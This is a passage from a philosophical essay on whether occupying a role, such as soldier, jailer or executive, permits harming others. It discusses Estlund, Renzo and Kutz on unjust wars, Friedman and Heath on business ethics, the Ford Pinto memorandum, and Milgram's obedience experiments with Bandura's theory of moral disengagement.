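The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007). He imagines a jailer named Jason who has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury has convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and everyone in it acted in good faith. The sentence is twenty years, and Jason could let the man escape without anyone knowing he meant to. Estlund thinks Jason may, and even must, lock him up. For readers who doubt this, he substitutes a guilty man who embezzled $1,000 and got twenty years, when anything over five is morally indefensible. He thinks Jason may still hold this man for the full term.

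Estlund agrees that the prisoner is wronged in both cases. But the court made the mistake, and he thinks Jason does nothing wrong by carrying out its decision.

This depends on the trial being an attempt to find out whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose that citizens instead vote on whether they would like him locked up, for any reason. Everyone has one vote, including the defendant, so the procedure is fair in a way. But nobody is trying to find out whether he is guilty, so Jason can no longer say that someone else is looking into it, as Linda Keen could about the isotope shortage.

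Estlund extends the argument to an executioner, Elizabeth, who could rig the switch to save a man she knows is innocent. He thinks that if the death penalty is ever just, she can have a duty to kill the man. McMahan denies this, and Estlund answers that anyone who treats her differently from Jason must explain why death matters. One difference is that a court can free a living prisoner if it discovers its mistake. Estlund sets that possibility aside, which is fair in a thought experiment. But the chance to correct mistakes is probably part of why deferring to courts seems reasonable, and that chance is gone once a soldier has killed someone on a mistaken order.

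### How many wars would qualify

Estlund calls his requirement the honest mistake standard, and he adds that authority covers only a limited "range of error". For a soldier, the conditions come to roughly this:

1. The order comes from a legitimate authority that has followed lawful procedures.
2. Those procedures include robust public debate, make a real effort to go to war only justly, and have a visible tendency to succeed.
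3. The government's view of the facts is not too unreasonable on the evidence, and the war would be just, or nearly so, if that view were true.
4. The act ordered is within the rules of war or close to them.

He thinks the procedures have to be democratic, because people reasonably disagree about who is wise enough to decide for everyone else. But elections aren't sufficient, and he lists warning signs, including restricted debate, serious official deception, a public that can't learn the relevant facts, and a political system dominated by those most eager for war. The soldier has to judge for himself whether his country's procedures are good enough.

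Estlund admits that the limits are vague. An order to give prisoners two meals a day when justice requires three might still bind, but an order to torture them would not. Luciano Venezia and Rodrigo Sánchez Brígido, in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023), argue that he hasn't adequately distinguished the seriously wrong orders that bind soldiers from those that don't, a distinction soldiers may have to make quickly.

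Estlund doesn't say how many wars would meet his conditions, but he says declarations of war have often lacked this authority. His argument doesn't license Rommel or the German in Poland to fight. The most plausible candidate he discusses is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and he assumes for the sake of argument that American politics met the standard. On that assumption, a soldier who correctly believed that Iraq was no serious threat still had a duty to fight, as long as the government's mistake was not too unreasonable. If he thought its claims were dishonest or utterly irrational, he might have been permitted or even required to refuse.

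In a fair trial, the accused hears the evidence against him and a lawyer answers it on his behalf. Debates about war also tend to lack this safeguard, because governments often keep their evidence secret and the people they plan to attack are seldom represented. Estlund considers adversarial debate crucial and thinks that protesters help soldiers by making an honest decision more likely. This seems right, but protesters are a poor substitute for a defense lawyer because they have to guess at the other country's intentions, whereas a lawyer has talked to his client.

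### The foreigner under fire

Suppose a war does meet the conditions. A democracy debates for months, concludes honestly but wrongly that its neighbour is about to attack, and strikes first. One of its soldiers shoots a border guard who is making tea. The guard had a right not to be shot before the vote, and he has done nothing since to lose it. He isn't subject to that government and had no vote in its decision. It is hard to see how its procedures, however careful, could reduce what its soldiers owe him.

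Massimo Renzo (2025) points out in *Fighting Unjust Wars* that the prisoner's position is different from the guard's. The court has authority over the prisoner as well as over Jason. If people have a duty to accept the decisions of legitimate courts, including mistaken ones, the reason Jason may hold the prisoner is also a reason for the prisoner to put up with being held. Nothing similar applies to the guard. Renzo thinks the same problem arises outside war, for example if a state orders its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that harms people in the next country.

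A tourist wrongly convicted abroad had no vote there either, and Jason could presumably hold him too, so the guard's lack of a vote is probably not what matters most. But the tourist came under the country's laws by entering it, and the court heard his side, whereas the guard stayed at home and nobody heard his. His own government may not speak for him either. Christiano (2025), in *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, says that democracies never go to war with each other, and if that is right, the guard's country is probably not a democracy.

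Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, says that a killing can wrong the victim without the soldier being the one who wrongs him, because the wrong may be entirely the state's. He doesn't claim that the guard has lost his right. His position is logically sound, but it needs a reason why the soldier doesn't wrong the guard. Without one, it looks like Hobbes's view that only the person who gives the command breaks the law of nature. There is such a reason in Jason's case, because the court was entitled to settle the matter for both him and the prisoner. Renzo finds it puzzling that, in the soldier's case, the guard's innocence could make the state's decision wrong but not the soldier's act.

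### A presumption in favour of obeying

Renzo still thinks that soldiers sometimes have a duty to fight in unjust wars. In 2025, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* published a symposium on his 2018 article *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, with comments by Christiano, Christopher Kutz and Estlund, and replies by Renzo.

Raz's soldier Jeremy treated an order as excluding most of the reasons against obeying it. For Renzo, an order from a legitimate state acting in good faith creates only a presumption that those reasons are excluded. A soldier overcomes the presumption if he is justified in believing that the war is unjust and is confident enough in that belief. He must then weigh the duty to obey against the duty not to help kill innocent people, and the duty not to help kill will nearly always outweigh the duty to obey. If he is less sure, he must obey, even if the war is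 in fact unjust. He must also look harder for a mistake when one is more likely or would be more serious.

Renzo bases the duty to obey on what states do for people. They enforce common standards so that people who disagree about justice can still respect each other's rights, and they couldn't do this if each order bound only those who had checked it. He compares orders with promises. If you promise to turn on a friend's garden sprinklers, you needn't inspect the wiring first, and the promise binds you unless you realise that the switch will electrocute a neighbour. But few people expect a garden switch to kill anyone, whereas a soldier knows that his orders involve killing. He is more like someone who has promised to shoot a stranger because a friend called the stranger dangerous, and who ought to check whether that is true before shooting.

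Christiano asks why a state couldn't have the authority to require soldiers to fight in just wars but not in unjust ones. Renzo replies that soldiers would then have to judge the war before they knew whether the order bound them, which defeats the purpose of having an authority. He also worries that a soldier with slight doubts might refuse to fight in a just war that was necessary to prevent the collapse of civilisation. Christiano accepts that disagreement among soldiers is a problem for his proposal. It may be manageable, though, because a soldier would have to judge only one or two wars in a career, unlike a driver who stops to judge every red light.

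Christiano also thinks that a democratic vote can bind people who are confident the decision is wrong. Suppose citizens disagree about striking first. One group thinks a probable attack justifies it, the other insists on near certainty, and after a long debate the first group wins the vote. On Renzo's view, the minority may refuse to fight if they are confident in their position and have good reasons for it. But for Christiano, treating fellow citizens as equals means accepting such decisions. He concludes that the minority face a dilemma between what they owe the majority and what they owe the foreigners, who took no part in the vote. This seems a fair description of their position, but the dilemma doesn't permit them to shoot the guard, because the vote settles only what citizens owe each other.

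### Jose and Hana

Kutz (2025), in *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, imagines Jose, a volunteer who serves a reasonably just state and fights abroad within the rules of war. Jose knew that people disagreed about the war, but his government's case seemed to have enough support. Years later, he accepts that the war was unjust and that much of the case for it was false or invented. Then he meets Hana, a villager he made a widow. Kutz thinks Jose can't tell her that he was justified at the time and that she should take her objections to his president. He thinks Jose had both a duty to obey and a duty to resist, and that neither overrode the other. This would explain why Jose should feel regret and why Hana is in a position to forgive him.

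(If ministers invented the evidence, they weren't acting in good faith, and on Renzo's view Jose never had a duty to obey. But he couldn't have known that when he enlisted.)

Renzo tests whether a conflict of duties is a real dilemma by asking whether each side would have a legitimate complaint if the agent chose the other. A soldier who is confident that the war is unjust doesn't face a dilemma, because his fellow citizens can't reasonably complain if he refuses to kill people he is confident are innocent. But Jose wasn't confident, so if he had refused to fight, his fellow citizens could have complained that he had let them down over a mere doubt. Since he obeyed, Hana can complain that he killed her husband despite that doubt. By Renzo's own test, Jose's case looks like the tragic choice that Kutz describes.

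Renzo also answers that people can properly regret things they were justified in doing. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, and it would be strange if he didn't want to apologise. This shows that regret doesn't prove there was a dilemma. But soldiers like Jose, unlike the driver, mostly kill on purpose.

Kutz worries, more practically, that soldiers will hardly ever become confident enough to refuse. Their government has an answer to every criticism, and nearly all wars beyond direct defence of the homeland are controversial. The courts may not help either. When a US Army captain sued in 2016 over his orders to fight ISIS, a court dismissed the case, partly because it held that only political institutions could answer such questions. If Kutz is right, Renzo's exception would save very few border guards.

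### Whether obedience can weigh against a life

Estlund's comment tries to show that authority might justify killing even an innocent person. He imagines that Crushia invades Nukraine with at least a million soldiers, most of whom have no real choice about fighting. They kill or severely injure no more than 450,000 people, a figure loosely based on the war in Ukraine. That is at most 0.45 victims per soldier over the whole war, so at almost any moment the average Crushian soldier poses no immediate threat to anyone. If only the threat of death or injury could justify killing such soldiers, Nukraine would have to give up more or less without a fight.

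Many people find that implausible, so they apparently accept killing some innocent soldiers to save a country's independence. Estlund adds that a vigilante might not be permitted to do this on his own initiative. If so, the order makes an otherwise wrongful killing permissible.

Renzo replies that losing self-government harms people, and that this harm can be weighed against deaths. Disobedience doesn't in itself make anyone's life go worse, so obedience can't be weighed in the same way. A soldier may need an order to be permitted to fight, even if the order gives him no reason to fight, just as turning eighteen lets someone drink legally without giving her a reason to drink. This is a good reply, and it explains why Renzo claims that orders exclude reasons instead of outweighing them. But exclusion faces the same difficulty here as it did with Jeremy and the tradesman's van, because the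 government still has to show that it can exclude the guard's claim not to be killed.

Estlund also describes a mistaken order to kill invaders who are willing aggressors but too badly supplied to stay for long, so killing them is unnecessary. The defenders' commanders reasonably believe it is necessary, and one soldier obeys even though he knows they are wrong. It does seem harsh to call him a murderer, but this may be because the people he kills chose to invade his country, whereas the border guard hasn't invaded anyone. Estlund concludes that it is neither obvious nor absurd that authority has this much moral weight, and that each side relies on intuitions the other doesn't share.

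### What a soldier could tell the border guard

The most promising answer to the guard appeals to his own interests. According to Christiano, Renzo argues that everyone, including foreigners, is better off if legitimate states can declare war and count on their soldiers, because such states seldom order unjust wars. Kutz adds that small countries depend on allies whose troops will come when ordered. So a soldier could tell the guard, "You are safer in a world where the armies of legitimate states obey their governments."

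Whether the guard is safer in that world depends on the alternative. Christiano doubts that the alternative is general violence, since states could still use their police to suppress armed groups. He thinks a better comparison might be a world in which soldiers have a duty to fight only in just wars. The guard might well be safer there, depending on how often soldiers can tell just wars from unjust ones and how often their governments are right. Suppose soldiers have doubts about ten wars that honest democracies order. If nine of the wars are just, refusing to fight in any of them abandons nine just wars to prevent one unjust one. Refusing looks much better if only four are just, but nobody in the symposium estimates the proportion.

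The answer also depends on the kind of war. A soldier whose own country is under invasion usually has little reason to doubt that his war is just, and he needs no special permission from his government to defend people. A soldier ordered to strike first, abroad and on secret evidence, has much more reason for doubt. He has the greatest need for his government's permission, but the argument for it is weakest in his case because he has more reason to doubt the war.

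Another answer would be to give the guard a hearing something like the prisoner's. Christiano thinks states should be bound in their dealings with each other by terms they could reasonably consent to. If an impartial international body, which both countries had agreed to obey, heard the guard's side before authorising an attack, its decision might have some authority over him as well as over the soldier. Even then, the guard's government might not represent him. The existing Security Council falls well short of this because, as Kutz points out, its permanent members can veto action in even the clearest cases. Without a procedure accountable to the guard, a soldier who trusted his own country's honest debate may have a good excuse for shooting, but the debate doesn't show that he was permitted to shoot.

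## What harm competition permits business executives to do

Executives claim permission to ruin people financially, and almost everybody grants it when the ruin comes from selling a better and cheaper product. If a new bakery sells better and cheaper bread, the old baker across the street may lose his shop and his savings. A burglar who cost him as much would go to prison, but the new baker has done nothing wrong, even if she knew from the start that this would happen.

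### A ruined rival and a poisoned river

An executive may put a rival baker out of business partly because he has no claim to his customers' money until they spend it in his shop. If he had a right to keep his customers, they would have a duty to go on buying his bread, and nobody thinks they do. So the executive doesn't need a special permission that comes from her role. A retired teacher who baked as a hobby and gave bread to the whole street could also put him out of business without wronging him.

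It also matters that someone else gains what he loses. Suppose he sells 200 loaves a day at $5 and has to drop his price to $4. He loses $200 a day, but his customers save the same amount. Economists call a loss that reaches a person only through prices a pecuniary externality. There is usually a further gain, because people buy more bread when it is cheaper and bakers look for less wasteful ways to make it.

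Suppose a paint factory saves $200 a day by dumping solvent in a river, and a family downstream loses $1,000 a day because the fish die. Nobody receives the $1,000 the family loses. The loss is an external cost, one that an exchange imposes on people outside it. It also distorts competition, because the factory can undercut a cleaner rival even though its paint costs more to make once we count the family's losses.

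These two explanations can lead to different conclusions. If dumping saved the factory $2,000 a day, it would gain more than the family lost, and someone who looked only at total wealth might approve. The family could still say that the factory has no right to poison their river, and that if dumping is worth so much, it can afford to pay them for permission first. They need only claim that strangers have a duty to them not to poison the fish, whereas workers at a mill closed by cheap imports would have to claim that strangers owed them their business. This difference remains even when competition does more harm than pollution, as when a town suffers more from losing its only mill than from a factory slightly dirtying its river.

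### Friedman's executive

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman described a corporate executive as an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. He said the executive should pursue this goal while obeying society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". He ended the essay by limiting business to "open and free competition without deception or fraud", so a manager who falsely tells the neighbours that his factory's fumes are harmless breaks Friedman's rules. People leave out these limits when they quote only his headline, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits.

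Within those limits, Friedman objected to executives who pursue social goals at the company's expense. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation, or hires less qualified workers to reduce poverty, is spending money that belongs to stockholders, customers or other employees. Friedman compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he thought was the government's job. He also doubted that executives would know how to achieve these goals. Someone who is good at making steel has no special knowledge of inflation, and holding down the price of steel might leave customers with more to spend on something else.

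Friedman thought an executive was also taxing the owners if he spent more on reducing pollution than the law required or the company's interests justified. But this assumes that the owners are entitled to whatever the company saves by polluting. If the family downstream has a claim not to have its river poisoned, the company owes it to them to stop dumping, just as it owes payment for its electricity. An executive who spends the company's money on either is meeting its obligations, not giving the owners' money to a good cause.

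Friedman's defence of markets gives the family grounds for complaint. In an ideal free market, he wrote, nobody can coerce anybody, and the parties to an exchange "benefit or they need not participate". The family gets no benefit and can't decline to participate. Friedman accepted that some matters need politics because unanimous agreement isn't always feasible, so he would presumably leave decisions about the river to the legislature. He added that people who want companies to do more than the law requires are trying to get round a majority they have failed to persuade.

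That is a reasonable answer where a legislature has considered the pollution of the river and set a limit. The executive can then say, as Linda Keen could about the isotopes, that someone else has considered the people he is disregarding. He can't say it if only his own chemists know what the solvent does, or if the family lives across a border. "Ethical custom" might cover these cases, but Friedman didn't explain what it includes, and dumping solvent may itself be the custom if every paint factory on the river does it.

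### Heath's limit

According to Russell, the philosopher Joseph Heath's market failures approach is a filtering view. It lets people in business set aside compassion, fairness and, within limits, honesty, so that they can compete freely. But they can't set aside efficiency, because that is the purpose of having markets. By efficiency Heath means Pareto efficiency, a state in which no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

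A manager may cut prices even if this causes great hardship to family-run shops, but he may not collude with his rivals to keep prices high. If all the bakers in a town agree to charge $7 for a loaf that costs $3 to bake, a customer willing to pay up to $6 goes without, and no baker gains anything from her loss. Economists call this a deadweight loss.

External costs are a standard example of market failure, so Heath's approach fills much of the gap that Friedman left. The executive should stop dumping solvent even if the law allows it. Another standard example is a seller who knows much more than the buyer. *A Normative Model of Professionalization* (Pouryousefi 2013), a thesis that Heath supervised, discusses patients who can't judge whether their doctor's advice is sound. If they distrust doctors, they may avoid treatment that would help them. Pouryousefi thinks professional norms exist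 to prevent such losses, and that managers are professionals too, because they rely on norms that create trust within the firm. In her view, roles can sometimes permit what would otherwise be wrong, but only to a limited extent and with the right institutional safeguards. Her reasoning about patients seems to count against a manufacturer who hides a failed crash test, since he exploits the same kind of ignorance.

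Heath's approach gives a better account of what executives may not do than of why they may ruin people. When the new baker cuts her price, the old baker ends up worse off, so the price cut isn't a Pareto improvement. Efficiency therefore has to justify the system of competition as a whole rather than each move in it. The old baker can then ask why he should lose his business for the sake of the system, much as the warehouse clerk could ask why a lawyer should humiliate her for the sake of the courts. A good answer to the baker is that he never had a right to keep his customers. But that answer is about what people owe each other, and it would hold even if competition were less efficient than economists think.

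Some critics think Heath's view does too little to rule out injustice. He allows managers to pay the lowest wages they can get away with, which many people find unconscionable. Russell sympathises, and thinks the most promising response is to add some reasons of fairness to those managers may not ignore. He cites Abraham Singer, who argued in 2016 that businesses remain accountable for certain "justice failures", particularly when a welfare state doesn't meet its own responsibilities. Endörfer and Larue argued in 2024 for further constraints against discrimination and harm.

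Singer's idea also bears on the ruined baker. The new baker can leave his welfare to the state if it provides medical care and a pension, but if it provides neither, bankruptcy could leave him without insulin. That hardly means she must bake worse bread, but executives plausibly owe something extra to people they already deal with, such as enough notice of a factory's closure for the workers to find other jobs. Even this duty might fall hardest on firms in poor countries, where governments often do least and profits can be thin.

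An executive might complain instead that Heath demands too much. Suppose ten paint factories dump solvent in the river, and treating it would add $2 to the price of a tin. If only one factory treats its solvent, its customers will go to the other nine, it may close, and the river will be nearly as dirty as before. This is a version of the argument that someone else would do the harm anyway, and it is sometimes true. If the river is already dead, the tenth factory's solvent may hurt nobody. Otherwise its solvent adds to the damage, and fear of bankruptcy doesn't permit a factory to poison a river any more than it would permit the old baker to poison his rival's flour. It does seem unfair for one company to bear the whole cost of being clean, which is a good reason for it to ask for a law that binds all ten. A company that lobbies against such a law can't keep blaming its competitors for its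 own pollution.

### The tobacco lobbyist

The tobacco lobbyist in Russell's example is Nick Naylor, from the satirical film *Thank You for Smoking* (2005). Naylor speaks for the tobacco industry on television, gets cigarettes into films, and persuades legislators not to put poison labels on the packets. In one scene he appears with a teenager who has lung cancer and argues that tobacco companies do not want to kill such valuable customers. He tells his son that the job takes "moral flexibility" and compares it to defending a murderer.

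Russell thinks promoting the financial interests of tobacco companies has much less value than helping an accused person face the state. But he treats Naylor's role as legitimate, because the companies are legal and Naylor works within the rules of a democracy. Keen thought she had to ignore the isotope shortage, but Naylor can choose whether to ignore public health, so people can fairly blame him when he does. Russell compares him to someone who uses the right to free speech to say obnoxious things. "I have a right to say it" doesn't answer a listener's objection, because the listener didn't deny that right. Similarly, a manager who pushes wages down may be within his rights and still be greedy.

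Naylor's rights probably don't settle even whether he wrongs anyone. A right to free speech mainly protects a speaker from being silenced. A man who spreads cruel but lawful gossip about his neighbour has that right, and he may still owe her an apology. Similarly, there may be good reasons to let tobacco companies lobby, but those reasons don't show that smokers have no complaint against Naylor. Russell calls Naylor's conduct permissible only "in the thin sense of being within his role rights". Acting within those rights is not enough to show that an executive has wronged nobody.

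Heath's approach could be harder on Naylor than Russell is. A poison label tells smokers something they need to know before they buy, so keeping it off the packet helps preserve a market failure. Heath doesn't let people in business ignore efficiency, so Naylor probably shouldn't fight the label, even honestly. Naylor's success also weakens Friedman's answer to outsiders, which relies on the legislature to protect them.

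### Ford's $11 calculation

In 1973 the Ford Motor Company calculated whether it was worth changing vehicles so that they would leak less fuel when they rolled over. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the figures from an internal memorandum:

| | Number | Amount for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
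| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of changing cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137 million |

On these figures, the change would cost nearly three times what it was worth.

The memorandum became notorious because of the Pinto, a small Ford whose fuel tank could leak and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) claimed that Ford had waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because, according to its cost-benefit analysis, making them sooner wasn't profitable. Many people concluded that Ford had calculated it would be cheaper to pay the victims than to fix the car.

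Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected this account in his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to the legal blog Overlawyered, he showed that the memorandum covered American cars in general, not just Pintos or even Fords, that it dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and that it didn't consider lawsuits. The figures fit his account, since Ford made only about 3 million Pintos in total. Ford wrote the memorandum for federal regulators to support its objection to a stricter rule, and took its values for deaths and injuries from the regulators' own work.

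So the memorandum is closer to lobbying, and doesn't record a decision to leave a fault in the Pinto. A judge should ask whether Ford's numbers were honest and whether the regulators could check them. A company that exaggerates the cost of a safety rule deceives the regulators whose job is to consider the passengers. But even honest estimates of the benefits could differ widely. Later estimates of the lives saved by the government's fuel-system standard ranged from 400 a year to none.

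No car is perfectly safe, and anyone who stops spending on safety at some point has in effect put a price on a life, even though some people find that monstrous. With Ford's other figures unchanged, the $11 change would have been worth making if the memorandum had valued a life at about $690,000. For each of the 12.5 million vehicles, 180 deaths amount to about one chance in 70,000 of a death, with the same chance of a serious burn. A buyer who knew this could reasonably pay the $11 or decline. Appealing to her choice is a better justification for omitting the change than comparing totals, because it gives a reason to the person at risk. But it works only if she knows the risk, and it doesn't cover passengers who had no say in the purchase, such as Richard Grimshaw, the minor who won the most famous lawsuit over the Pinto.

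Schwartz's correction doesn't settle whether the Pinto was acceptably safe. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports several of the statistics he examined, some favourable to the car and some not. Each year the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. Its overall death rate was 8.7 per cent below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7 per cent below it in 1976. But its death rate in rear-end crashes with fire was 2.74, compared with 2.24 for comparable cars. Schwartz warned against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, partly because the comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, which didn't have its tank in the back. The Chevrolet Vega passed rear-end crash tests that the Pinto failed. In 1978, after federal regulators found the fuel system defective, Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million cars, and fitted a plastic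 shield to the front of the tank.

A driver burned in a Pinto therefore has a weak complaint if she objects only that Ford compared costs with risks. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that two weeks before Grimshaw's case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court issued an opinion that, in Schwartz's view, encouraged manufacturers to make such comparisons. He believed that many still avoided them because juries found them unconscionable. The driver has a much stronger complaint if Ford knew that the tank was more dangerous than those in similar cars and didn't tell her. Early crash tests showed that the tank was vulnerable at fairly low speeds, though no reports from the time suggest that Ford's engineers were especially worried.

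### What a duty to shareholders adds

Suppose the worst version of the story were true, and an executive had hidden a dangerous fault to save $11 a car. He might say he owed it to the shareholders, who had trusted him with their money. He does have a duty to them, which forbids him to spend the company's money on a yacht for himself or, if Friedman is right, on fighting inflation.

Two companies might sell the same car with the same hidden fault, one owned entirely by the woman who runs it and the other by 100,000 pensioners who have hired a manager. If a passenger in each company's car is burned because someone hid the fault, their complaints are equally strong. The manager's duty to the pensioners therefore gives him no permission to hide the fault that the woman doesn't also have, since such a permission would weaken his passenger's complaint. The pensioners cannot waive that complaint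 either, just as a lawyer's client cannot waive a witness's.

A manager may consider what a safety improvement would cost the pensioners, but a calculation like Ford's already includes that cost. A duty to shareholders wouldn't increase the $137 million, whether owners, customers or workers ended up paying it. Treating the duty as a further reason against the improvement therefore counts the same money twice.

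A duty to shareholders can require an executive to do something he was already permitted to do. Russell attributes a view like this to Heath. A woman who owns her bakery may take pity on the old baker and keep her prices up, while a manager who runs a bakery for other people may owe it to them to compete. But Russell notes that managers usually have broad discretion over how to serve shareholders, so a manager who says he had no choice is often exaggerating. Friedman also allowed that an executive's conscience might lead him to refuse to work for particular companies, or to leave his job. An executive could resign, for example, if his shareholders insisted on hiding a dangerous fault.

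## How occupying a role affects a person's judgment of harm

An executive who hides a dangerous fault may sincerely feel that his job allows it. *Moral Disjunction and Role Coadunation in Business and the Professions* (Mota and Morrison, 2023) discusses the banks that misreported their borrowing costs to manipulate LIBOR, a reference interest rate, and profit on their derivatives. The trader Tom Hayes told British investigators that his conduct was "just part of doing my job", and many other bankers agreed with brokers who said the same. (The UK Supreme Court quashed Hayes's conviction in 2025 because the judge had misdirected the jury.) These people had families they cared for, and one volunteered at a retirement home.

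If holding a role makes people feel permitted to do harm whether or not they are, that feeling is poor evidence that they are permitted. For more than sixty years, psychologists have studied how roles and orders affect people. But their best-known experiments mostly measure what people do, not what they judge to be permissible, and people sometimes do things they think are wrong.

### Twenty-six men out of forty

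For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited forty men from the New Haven area who thought they were joining a study of memory at Yale. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to punish each wrong answer by pressing the next of thirty switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks weren't real. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

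Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that about 1 per cent of people would go to the end. Of the 40 men who took part, 26 did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Of the 14 men who refused to continue, nine stopped after the first or second time the learner pounded on the wall.

Many of the men in Milgram's obedience experiment sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, one so violent that Milgram had to stop the session. Their distress suggests they had not concluded that their assigned role of teacher made it acceptable to give someone electric shocks. The experiment is good evidence that people in a subordinate position will do things that horrify them, but weaker evidence that the position changes their opinion of those things.

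Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his obedience experiment, and a clear majority obeyed to the end in only some of them. According to Scientific American, almost everyone went to 450 volts in a pilot study where the learner gave no sign of how he felt, and results were similar when the teacher helped with the procedure but someone else pressed the lever. The share fell to 40 per cent when the teacher sat in the same room as the learner. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reported that only 4 of 40 went to the end after seeing two other teachers (also actors) refuse. Nobody went to the end when two experimenters gave opposite instructions.

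In Milgram's obedience experiments, a teacher who hears nothing from the learner has less reason to think he is hurting anyone, so perhaps he has less reason to stop. But the learner has the same complaint about being shocked whether he is in the next room or beside the teacher, and whoever presses the lever. If people's reluctance to cause harm depends this much on where the victim sits, a manager who feels comfortable about fumes drifting over a distant neighbourhood should not be much reassured by that feeling.

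### Whether they felt like instruments

Milgram's explanation in the book was that people can act in two modes. In the autonomous mode, they direct their own conduct. In what he called the agentic state, they see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes, so they don't feel responsible for the results. They still have a conscience, but they mostly judge themselves by how well they do what the authority expects.

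In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) think Milgram was broadly right that obedient participants felt like instruments of the experimenter, but they report two findings that don't fit this view well. First, when Milgram asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves, those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Second, of the four phrases the experimenter used to urge participants to continue, the first three are requests or statements about what the experiment needs, and only the fourth is plainly an order. Someone who feels like an instrument ought to respond best to an order, but participants who reached the fourth phrase refused.

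Grzyb and Dolinski answer that participants may have felt more responsible afterward than they did while pressing the switches, and that a polite request from a professor can sound like a command. They add that the fourth phrase contradicts an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time. These replies are fair, but they make the theory harder to test, because it now fits both people who accept responsibility and people who resist commands.

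Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009 made Milgram's experiment ethically acceptable by stopping at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment* reports that about 70 per cent obeyed. In Milgram's version with the same demand, 33 of 40 went past 150 volts, so obedience had perhaps fallen a little. Milgram's figure of 65 per cent, which is sometimes used for this comparison, is less suitable because it was the share who went to 450 volts. Burger's study suggests that Milgram's results weren't peculiar to the early 1960s, but it can't show what people would do at dangerous voltages or what their state of mind would be.

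Some participants may also have seen through the deception. Milgram wrote in 1963 that with few exceptions the men believed in the shocks, and when he asked them to rate how painful the last ones were on a 14-point scale, the average answer was 13.42. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues published a reanalysis of an unpublished study by one of his assistants, which covered many versions of the experiment. They reported that people who were sure the learner was in pain were more likely to disobey, while many of those who continued had doubts. If so, the results are weaker evidence of people's willingness to hurt others. However, participants gave these answers afterwards, when a man who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to say he had never quite believed the shocks were real.

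The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject the agentic state. On their account, engaged followership, people continue because they identify with science and the experimenter and think they are helping with something worthwhile. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Engaged followership and toxic science* with an online analogue of Milgram's procedure. In two studies, people completed more of an unpleasant task when they thought it served neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study didn't find this difference. Participants in these studies didn't think they were giving anyone electric shocks, so even the positive results are only suggestive. Grzyb and Dolinski add that participants in another experiment obeyed just as much when they thought the shocks were part of a commercial marketing test.

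The two accounts suggest different questions to ask someone who claims a role-based permission. A person in an agentic state feels that the harm isn't his doing, much as Hobbes said of people who obey commands. An engaged follower knows that it is his doing and thinks it serves a good cause. Brougham sounds much more like an engaged follower, who can at least give a reason for the harm. A judge can then ask whether the cause is as good as he thinks and whether the cause requires this particular harm.

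Another possibility is that many participants had no view about permission and simply dreaded causing a scene. Milgram noticed that they were afraid of seeming rude. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of versions of his experiment in which on average 55 per cent of people went to the end when stopping meant confronting the experimenter, but only 11 per cent when it didn't. This difference suggests that much of the obedience came from embarrassment.

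In their own experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski varied the role itself. They argue that Milgram's "teacher" was really an examiner, because he never taught the learner anything. They had 40 Polish participants act as examiners and another 40 first spend about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables. The experiment stopped at 150 volts, which 36 of the 40 examiners and 31 of the 40 teachers reached. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the teachers did need significantly more prompting to go on. Grzyb and Dolinski conclude that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" people's behaviour, which is much too strong for these figures. The teachers also spent time working with the learner, so the effect, if there is one, may not come from the role.

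### Eight ways to feel better about it

Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is more directly about judgment. Bandura thought that people usually keep themselves in line by anticipating guilt, but that they can switch this off for particular acts while keeping the same moral standards. He described eight ways of doing so:

- They tell themselves that the act serves a worthy purpose.
- They give it a milder name.
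- They compare it with something worse.
- They displace responsibility onto whoever gave the order.
- They diffuse responsibility across a group, so that nobody seems to have done much.
- They ignore or play down the harm.
- They think of the victims as less than human.
- They blame the victims.

Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, say that displacement and diffusion of responsibility work by obscuring a person's part in causing harm. Displacement requires a superior to hold responsible, but diffusion can happen among colleagues alone. An engineer who conceals a failed crash test because his manager told him to may displace responsibility onto the manager. If six departments each handle one page of the test report, everyone in them can feel that somebody else concealed the failure.

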